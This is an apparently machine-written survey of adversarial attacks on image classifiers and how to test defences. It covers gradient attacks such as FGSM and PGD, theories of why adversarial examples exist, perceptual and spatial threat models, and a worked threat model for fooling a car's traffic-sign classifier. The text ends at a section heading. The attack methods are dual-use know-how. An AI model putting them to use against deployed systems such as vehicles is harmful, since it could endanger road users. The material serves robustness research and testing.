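# Adversarial attacks on deep vision models since 2018: perturbing images and video, defending against it, and testing the defence

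## What an adversarial perturbation is and why it works

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes and applies to an input to make a model answer wrongly. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A deep neural network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a perturbed copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since found it in networks that outline, detect or track objects. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) explains that the effect became a security concern because vehicle autopilots, cash machines with face recognition and phones that unlock by face all depend on such networks. Ordinary sensor noise of the same size rarely causes these errors. The attacker's change works because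 of its direction, and most of the mathematics below is about how to find that direction and why it exists.

### Images, scores and gradients

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale each number to lie between 0 and 1, so one step in an 8-bit image is 1/255. The image is then a vector x with n = 150,528 entries. A classifier turns x into a raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

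The loss L(x, y) measures how wrong the network is on an image x with true label y. It is most often the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the loss depends on each weight, can also compute how it depends on each pixel value. This gives the input gradient ∇ₓL, a vector of n numbers, each of which is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

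The attack is then a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that will

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every entry i.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. ε is the perturbation limit, and ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, which measures the size of the change. The two most common norms in the literature are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 lets every value in the image change by up to four intensity levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²), so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them.

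A norm only approximates what a person would notice, so Akhtar and colleagues also give a broader definition, in which the attacker may use any image that people would still give the original label. This includes visible stickers and wholly synthetic images, which no norm limit describes.

The attack above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong answer t, so it minimises L(x + δ, t) instead. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights or gradients and must work from the model's outputs or from another model. The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

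Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated ε. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack. Most published figures come from CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 colour images (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. Early papers also used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

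### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest case has no deep network in it. Suppose a model computes a single score w·x, multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products. A perturbation δ shifts that score by w·δ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that under an ℓ∞ limit the largest possible shift comes from moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

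δ = ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

For a 224 × 224 image with n = 150,528 pixel values, m = 0.01 and ε = 4/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0157, or about 23.6. If the changes keep the same size but have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is then ε · m · √n, or about 0.06, if every weight has size 0.01. The aligned perturbation shifts the score √n, or about 388, times as much, although both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm (4/255) and the same ℓ2 norm (about 6.1).

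This arithmetic explains why sampling random points near an image is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues observed this when they discovered such examples, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise also gave little protection. A network trained on images with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

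The arithmetic leaves one thing open. A shift of 23.6 changes the answer only if the gap between the highest score and its rival is smaller than that, and nothing in the calculation fixes the gap. For at least one real linear model it was small enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%; at ε = 0.25 the aligned perturbation raised the error rate to 99%. (An ε of 0.25 is large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read the perturbed ones without difficulty.)

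### The first generation of attacks, 2013 to 2017

Szegedy and colleagues started from the opposite end of the problem. They did not fix a limit and maximise the loss; they asked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. That is hard to solve directly, because the condition "the network answers t" gives an optimiser no slope to follow. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the method, it turns the condition into a penalty:

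minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t), with x + δ a valid image,

and searches over the constant c for the value that yields the closest adversarial example. The attack takes its name, L-BFGS, from the general-purpose optimiser that does the work. It was slow. It also produced the surprise that made black-box attacks conceivable: *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts that perturbations computed for one network fooled several others as well. This is transfer.

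Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with one step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as if it were linear around x and puts the input gradient where the linear example had the weights:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

One gradient computation per image is enough to produce an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation of size ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits.

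A network is not linear, however, and a single long step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues took many short steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that it never strays more than ε from the original image:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

To aim at a target t, the attacker subtracts the gradient of L(xₖ, t) instead of adding that of L(xₖ, y). Madry and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a textbook technique that follows each step that raises the loss with a return to the allowed region. The attacker makes this return by clipping under an ℓ∞ limit, and by shrinking any δ longer than ε to length ε under an ℓ2 limit. Madry and colleagues argued that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses only first-order gradients, and built a training method around it. PGD remains the core of most white-box testing.

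DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, returned to the smallest perturbation in order to put a number on robustness. If the boundary between two classes were flat, with g(x) the gap between their logits and w the gradient of that gap, the shortest way across would be

δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

Real decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates each one as flat around the current point, moves to the nearest, and repeats until the label changes. It measures robustness as the length of this path divided by the length of the image vector, averaged over a test set.

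Carlini and Wagner had a particular defence in their sights. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network, and earlier attacks failed against it. Their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ a valid image,

where f is zero or negative exactly when the network answers t. A suitable f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. Working with logits avoids the probabilities, which can saturate so close to 0 or 1 that their gradient all but vanishes. The attack defeated defensive distillation, at a higher computing cost than its predecessors.

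PGD and FGSM give a tester the model's robust accuracy at one chosen ε. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack give a distance for each image, which the tester can use to calculate robust accuracy at every ε.

Two further attacks tested how far the constraints would stretch. Su and colleagues limited the number of altered pixels and showed that one can suffice:

minimise L(x + δ, t), subject to at most one pixel of δ being non-zero.

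Their method finds the pixel's position and colour by differential evolution, a trial-and-selection search that needs only the model's outputs, which makes it an early black-box attack. It works best on small images of 64 × 64 pixels or less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went the other way and looked for a single δ that works on most images:

Pr(answer on x + δ ≠ answer on x) ≥ a chosen rate, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

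with the probability taken over the whole distribution of images. The algorithm runs through a set of images, pushes each across its nearest boundary as DeepFool does, adds the pushes together and projects the sum back to the limit. Akhtar and colleagues report that universal perturbations with about 4% of the image's norm changed the answer on roughly 80% of images for popular ImageNet networks of the period. Perturbations computed from as few as 2,000 images still managed about 50%. At that size people can often see a slight texture.

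### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations work because deep networks are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easy to train, but a nearly linear function of many inputs has the weakness shown in the worked example. Researchers had first supposed that networks are so non-linear that isolated pockets of error lie scattered around every image. That would not easily explain why one δ can mislead a network on most photographs, and often mislead a different network too. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that isolated pockets would be in different places in different networks.

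The hypothesis predicts that a one-step attack should work, that adversarial examples should fill broad regions, and that different networks should make the same mistakes because each resembles the linear classifier fitted to the same data. Experiments gave some support to all three predictions. Along the gradient-sign direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. When a deep network and a plain softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear, matched the deep network's wrong class in only 54.3% of such cases, and its average confidence when fooled was just 1.2%.

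Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption. A network made of rectified linear units is linear within each patch of its input space, and their algorithm finds every point where a line through image space crosses from one patch to the next. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would share a patch. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line between them crossed many patches, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient measured at the original image was off by more than 250% on average along that line. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer patches for the same change in input.

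That weakens the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but it affects the underlying arithmetic less. FGSM requires the signs of the gradient entries to stay correct on balance, which they can do even when the magnitudes vary a great deal, and 150,528 small changes in mostly the right direction still add up. The linear hypothesis never explained why the weights should line up with patterns that people cannot see.

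#### Features that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models rely on the patterns that perturbations exploit because those patterns predict the label. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image x. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) over the data is at least some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, so that the average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ is at least some γ > 0. Non-robust features are useful but not robustly useful. Training for accuracy alone does not favour "has ears" over a faint texture if both predict "cat" equally well.

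The experiment behind the claim runs as follows:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled images only.
5. Measure its accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

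The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, against 95.3% for a network with normal training data. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, it would have scored about 10%, the rate of guessing. In a harsher version, every class had one fixed wrong class assigned to it, so a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would be steered away from the correct answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. The harsher version matters because some visible, robust evidence for the target class might leak into the perturbed images, and Goh showed that such leakage does account for a little accuracy when the target is random.

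The theory explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile features. It also predicts that training for accuracy will keep producing vulnerable models until something in the training discourages these features. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that these features are the only cause, and they cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't use them.

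In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on real images. They then followed Nakkiran and generated examples that fooled one network without changing the answers of several others, which differed from it only in their random starting weights. A new network trained on these examples learned almost nothing about real images, with accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%. Mild flips, crops and rotations returned 85.7% of these examples to the correct label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label under the same treatment. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

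How common the bugs are depends on ε. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks barely altered the sibling networks' outputs. At 8/255, the limit most CIFAR-10 work uses, the share was 0.2%. This measurement rests on the assumption that whatever transfers between siblings is a feature of the data, which is plausible for these networks but unproven. If it holds, useful but fragile features account for nearly everything an ordinary attack exploits at the standard limit, and bugs matter mainly for very small perturbations.

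Another result from Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They built a training set with as few non-robust features as possible and found that ordinary training on it gives a fairly robust network. In the replication, that network kept 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where a network trained directly on adversarial examples kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues traced the shortfall to fragile features that the new network had built from the supposedly clean data.

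#### Geometry in many dimensions

Another argument holds that no classifier can avoid adversarial perturbations, whatever features it uses. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied points on high-dimensional spheres and proved that the share of points a model gets wrong sets an upper limit on the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, regardless of the model. That distance is greatest when all the errors lie in a single cap at one end of the sphere. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even that cap is close to almost every point. On a unit sphere in n = 150,528 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, the cap begins about 2.33/√n, or 0.006, from the equator, while two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

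In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They showed that most images have an adversarial example within a small ℓ2 distance, provided the images of a class are not too concentrated in one part of the cube. Their guarantee is weaker under the ℓ∞ norm.

The argument depends on a condition that may not hold for photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) states that the probability of an adversarial example approaches 1 as n grows if the peak density of each class stays bounded. Almost all of the cube consists of images of static. Photographs occupy a minute part of it, and there is no reason to expect their density to stay bounded. The theorems also apply to any classifier, including a person. Applied to photographs, they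 would make human viewers equally easy to fool, but an adversarial example is by definition one that people still see correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment, takes the geometry as a warning and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Adversarial errors are avoidable even on the spheres benchmark of Gilmer and colleagues. One class lies at radius 1.0 and the other at radius 1.3, so a simple rule separates them perfectly, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that produces a robust classifier on this benchmark, where standard networks have great difficulty. The obstacle here is that ordinary training does not find the robust solution. For learning in general, *Existence of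 Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites results by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, and by Bubeck and colleagues that it can require far more computation.

#### Features that share the same neurons

The newest candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has neurons. Researchers who study what networks compute often model a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one per feature. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if most features are absent from most images, it can fit many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so activating feature i by an amount a also activates feature j by a times the overlap of their directions.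 On normal images, these stray contributions are few and the network suppresses them. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose stray contributions all push the same way, and can do so again at the next layer, so that small effects add up as they do in the linear example.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, noticed that vulnerability rose with superposition in very small networks, but hesitated to say how much it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued more strongly for this explanation. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer increases superposition. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features settle into opposite pairs. Adversarial training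 (training on adversarial examples) reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference between features in the networks they compared.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so the evidence from such networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that differed in robustness. They fitted sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, to each version. With a given number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust classifiers more accurately, as would be expected if those classifiers had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images (351 against 126), while FGSM examples hardly changed the count.

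If superposition is the main cause, a network must lose capacity to become robust, since it has to give up some of the extra features it had packed in. That is consistent with robust models usually losing clean accuracy, but so is the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis can also accommodate the relabelling experiment by supposing that perturbations are made of interfering pieces of useful features. A theory that can fit so many results needs a test it could fail. The decisive test would be to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, but this is not yet possible. The theory also doesn't explain an older result. The logistic regression that went from 1.6% to 99% error has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, so adversarial examples can arise without superposition, though it may well worsen the problem in deep networks.

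### What changed after 2018

These disputes did not slow research on attacks. Akhtar and colleagues date the first generation of this work to the years before 2018, and count more than 3,000 further papers on attacks and defences by the time of their survey. The second generation, as they call it, mostly uses the ideas above but makes them work under less restrictive conditions.

Attacks first improved through better optimisation. Dong and colleagues added momentum to iterated FGSM, so that each step keeps part of the previous ones. Others separated the direction of a perturbation from its length, or chose better starting points. Later work automated the step size and replaced the loss. These refinements matter as much for defence as for attack, because a defence that withstands a badly tuned PGD attack may fail against a well-tuned one.

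Attackers also learned to work with less access to the target model. Most first-generation attacks need its weights. Some later attacks use only the single label a deployed system returns, while others compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it also fooling the target.

Attacks also spread from classification to other tasks. A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector proposes many boxes, a segmentation network labels every pixel, and a tracker has to be misled frame after frame. The attacker must therefore define a wrong answer for each task and build a loss for it.

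Attacks can also work in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues had already printed an adversarial photograph of a washing machine and shown that a phone's recognition app, viewing the print through the camera, labelled it a safe. A perturbation that has to survive printing, distance and changing light can seldom be limited to a few steps per pixel on the 0–255 scale. Much of the later physical work therefore drops invisibility and uses patterned patches, altered objects or projected light, which passers-by may well see but have no reason to find suspicious.

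## Deciding what the attacker may change, know and gain

Robust accuracy only has meaning for a stated threat model, so a tester has to fix the threat model before running any attack. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ℓ∞ adversarial examples, and it labelled 86.8% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 49.0% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, 19.2% under an ℓ2 limit of 1, and 4.8% when the attacker could bend the image slightly. An attack limited by a learned measure of visual similarity reduced its accuracy to zero.

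### What the standard limits permit

Most published tests use one of three limits on how much the attacker may change the input. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 separately, and the two are not interchangeable.

| Limit | Largest change to one value (0–255 scale) | Change per value if all change equally | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
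| ℓ∞ 8/255, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ 4/255, ImageNet | 4 | 4 | 6.09 |
| ℓ2 0.5, CIFAR-10 | 127 | 2.3 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attacker can make a change whose ℓ2 length is 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit, while an ℓ2 attacker can turn a mid-grey value black, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Papers also use different scales for pixel values. Laidlaw and colleagues give an ℓ2 limit of 1,200 for values from 0 to 255, which is 4.7 on the 0-to-1 scale.

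These limits are meant to keep the change invisible. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an ImageNet photograph and its perturbed version, in either order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank screen in between. Participants called 11% of the pairs different at ℓ∞ 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. At this image size, 4/255 is therefore close to invisible, but 8/255 is not. The result does not carry over directly to CIFAR-10's much smaller images.

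### Where norms and human vision disagree

An ideal limit would allow every change that people overlook and exclude every change that makes them see something else. Limits based on norms do neither. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 photographs after a slight rotation or shift. The photographs looked much the same to a person, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The largest change was at least 0.87, about 28 times the standard ℓ∞ limit, and the ℓ2 length was at least 15.83, about 32 times the standard ℓ2 limit.

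To test for the opposite failure, they recruited 399 people and had separate groups label original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered within the same limit to mislead people as well. With an ℓ2 limit of 6 on CIFAR-10, people correctly labelled 93% of the original images, 89% of the ordinary adversarial examples and 57% of the images meant to mislead them. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, they correctly labelled 91%, 79% and 36%. A small norm therefore does not guarantee that an image keeps its label. But these limits are 12 and 3 times the standard ones, so the experiment does not show that standard tests often change what people see. A later human study did find some ℓ∞ examples that no longer fit their label.

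Raising ε, the limit on the size of a perturbation, makes a test stricter, but it can also allow changes that alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that models trained to resist norm-bounded changes on MNIST kept the same prediction even after the digit itself had changed.

### Changing a few pixels, the shape or the colours

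A sparse attack may change only k pixels, but by any amount. This ℓ0 limit suits an attacker who can reach only a few places in the image, and it also describes dead sensor pixels and specks of dirt. If the pixels have to lie together, the attack becomes an adversarial patch. The number of changed pixels doesn't reliably predict whether people will still see the original label, so whoever sets k needs people to label the altered images. In the digit study by Sharif and colleagues, an automatic attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, and people still read 97% of the digits correctly. When a member of the team altered the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels (about 35 out of 784), people read only 3% correctly.

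Rotations and shifts need only three numbers: an angle θ and a displacement (a, b). The pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b).

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width or height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They tried 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 92.62% to 2.80% under the worst combination for each image, and to 60.93% under a random one. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 75.96% to 31.42% under the worst combination and to 63.39% under a random one.

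Gradients are of little use for finding the most damaging angle and shift. A gradient attack with 200 steps left the CIFAR-10 classifier at 62.69% accuracy, while taking the worst of ten random tries lowered it to 20.13%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient attack gets stuck on them. A tester who ran only PGD would badly overstate this model's robustness.

This threat model is useful wherever a camera may be tilted or an object off-centre, with or without an attacker. Rotation can push part of the object out of the frame, which could make the original label wrong. Engstrom and colleagues prevented this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 6.55%. The tester must also check whether the correct label depends on orientation, as it does for arrows.

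Spatial warps are more flexible. Xiao and colleagues' StAdv attack moves each pixel by its own small amount and keeps the movements smooth across the image, so that shapes bend without tearing. At a medium setting, participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed 17% of these changes. Warps are good for exposing a model that has learned to resist changes in brightness but not in shape. Warping can turn one digit into another, so people should check the label by looking at the warped image alone.

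Colour attacks such as ReColorAdv use one function to map each colour in the picture to a new one, with a limit on how far any colour may move. The result resembles a change of lighting, white balance or paint. People notice it more readily, in 42% of the pairs at a medium setting and 75% at a large one. A visible tint usually doesn't change the correct label, so separate tests are needed for whether people notice the change and whether they would label the picture differently. Some classes, such as ripe and unripe fruit, are defined partly by colour and need a tighter limit.

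Robustness carries over unevenly between these families. The ℓ∞-trained classifier described at the start of this section kept 54.5% accuracy against the colour attack but 4.8% against warps.

### Limits on perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover all these families with a single limit. They used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how two images activate a trained network. At each position in each layer, it scales the activities of the channels to a vector of length one. It then divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The limit is

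‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where x̃ is the changed image. The rule for staying within it is harder to apply than clipping, because φ is itself a network. One of their attacks, LPA, replaces the rule with a penalty and maximises

(highest wrong logit − correct logit) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ − ε).

The attack starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result exceeds the limit. The other attack, PPGD, adapts PGD to the new distance.

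When AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was the comparison network, the average distance for each attack correlated strongly with the share of changes that people noticed (r = 0.94). The limit also allows more damaging attacks at similar visibility. People noticed 9% of PPGD changes at a medium setting and 11% of ℓ∞ changes at 4/255. Each attack was tested against a classifier trained to resist it, and PPGD succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the ℓ∞ attack. Nearly every image that was vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack or a warp was also vulnerable to LPA. A perceptual limit is therefore a good test of whether a defence works beyond the changes it trained on.

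An average correlation doesn't protect individual images, however, because an attacker can also fool the network that measures similarity. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes an attack that starts from one photograph and pulls it towards a different one, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original at that of a slightly noisy copy. The results look clearly different from the original to people. Conversely, small changes can greatly increase the distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can reverse which image such metrics rate as closer to a reference. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes adversarial training for the metric itself, which may make such attacks harder, although a network still measures the similarity.

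Older similarity formulas are no more reliable. SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and gives identical images a score of 1, gave only 0.36 to an image of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. Sharif and colleagues also found that it gave 0.95 to a portrait and a copy with another actor's face swapped in, but 0.87 to the same portrait and a noisy copy. Human labels remain the check that matters, and collecting them need not be slow. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a person's similarity judgements within the search and reports that it converges in a few rounds.

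### Unrestricted examples

An unrestricted attack can generate a new image instead of altering a photograph. A generative model G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image, and the attacker searches for a z such that G(z) shows a cat but the classifier gives it another label. To stay near a real photograph, the attacker can first find the photograph's code z₀ and require ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ ε. A small change in z may alter the pose, the fur or the background, and these changes would be enormous under any pixel norm.

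The attacker can also use a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. After some of these steps, the attacker changes the image slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and the remaining steps move it back towards a natural-looking image. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) say that changes to such internal representations often transfer better between models than pixel changes do.

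This is the right threat model when the attacker may submit any picture, as on a service that screens uploads. It is also the hardest to check, because telling the generator to draw a cat doesn't guarantee a cat, and a limit set in latent space doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of visible change. Guo and colleagues list the Fréchet Inception Distance as a measure of imperceptibility, but it compares whole collections of images, so it can't confirm the label of a single image. People have to label every example that counts as a success, preferably without seeing the prompt or the source photograph.

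### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker may have partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights. Many papers call this grey-box, but Akhtar and colleagues prefer "restricted knowledge white-box" because even partial knowledge of a model's internals can help a great deal. They also divide query-based attacks into score-based ones, which use the model's confidence, and decision-based ones, which use only its label. Attackers differ in where they can intervene: a digital attacker sets the exact pixel values that enter the model, whereas a physical attacker can only change the scene that the camera captures.

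White-box access is the sensible default when testing a defence, because secrecy may not last. Testing against an attacker with limited access is also worthwhile if the owner wants to know how difficult an attack would be today, but the result then depends on the query budget. The attacker's goal also affects the measured success rate. An untargeted attack on a 1,000-class model can succeed by changing the predicted label from one dog breed to another. A targeted attack usually succeeds less often, but its success rate is more informative about a specific harm.

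### Worst case or probability

All the measures so far ask whether any permitted change defeats the model. Probabilistic robustness asks how many do. For an image x with label y, it is

PR(x) = Pr(the answer on x + δ is y),

with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models on this measure. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0% under AutoAttack, yet under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, close to the standard ℓ∞ limit, it kept the right answer 97.64% of the time. Random changes mostly cancel out, as the linear example in the previous section showed. An average can hide fragile images, so the benchmark also reports ProbAcc, the share of images whose PR reaches a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 99% it was 89.82%.

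Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness without extra effort, since a PGD-trained network scored 99.63% and an ordinary network 97.64%. But both figures count only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives about 83.5% for the PGD-trained network and 92.6% for the ordinary one (ignoring errors that noise corrects). The ordinary network is therefore the better choice at this noise level, but at a noise level of 0.12 the PGD-trained network does better, with 79.5% against 44.6%.

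Probabilistic robustness is the right measure for sensor noise, vibration and weather, provided the distribution of changes resembles what the system will meet and an occasional error is tolerable. It can be badly misleading against an attacker. If one permitted change in 1,000 causes an error, an attacker who tries 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of finding one that does. Worst-case robustness is the right measure whenever someone can choose the change or keep trying.

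### A threat model for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a car's camera crops each sign to a small image, and a classifier labels the sign. An attacker wants passing cars to misclassify a sign and can alter the sign but not the cars' software. The values below are illustrative.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Rotation up to 15°, shifts up to 10%, mild warps, and colour shifts within the range of fading and street lighting |
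| Access | Full knowledge of the weights; in a separate run, only the label that the car displays |
| Query budget | None needed with the weights; 10,000 per sign without them |
| Goal | A dangerous misreading: "stop" as anything else, or a speed limit as a higher one |
| Measure of success | Share of all test signs that at least one permitted change turns into a dangerous misreading |

The angle is smaller than in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments because a "keep right" arrow points diagonally down. If it is rotated more than 22.5° towards the horizontal, it is closer to the horizontal "turn right" arrow, and the classifier would be correct to change its answer. Colour needs similar care, since red and blue mark different orders.

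Full access is realistic because every car contains a copy of the model, and an attacker can buy a car. The query budget is equivalent to showing that car one image per second for just under three hours, which is more than enough to try a complete grid of 775 rotations and shifts.

The tester runs every attack on every sign and keeps the worst result. Five people who have not seen the original then label each altered sign, and the attack counts as a success only if most of them still give the true label. If many attacks fail this check, the limits are too wide. The results should also include ordinary robust accuracy and a white-box ℓ∞ test at 8/255. The ℓ∞ test is only for comparison with published models, because nobody at the roadside can set individual pixel values.

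Rain, dirt and camera shake need a separate probabilistic test that draws changes from recordings of real drives. To claim with 95% confidence that the model errs on a given sign under fewer than 1 in 1,000 such changes, the tester needs about 3,000 independent draws without an error.

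## Attacking a model whose weights are known

A tester who has the weights will usually start with PGD, because it takes little compute and often works. But it can miss nearly all the adversarial examples that a better attack finds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier whose clean accuracy was 81.3%. A gradient attack on the usual cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%. The same kind of attack with another loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, reduced it to 41.2%.

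### Why plain PGD overstates robustness

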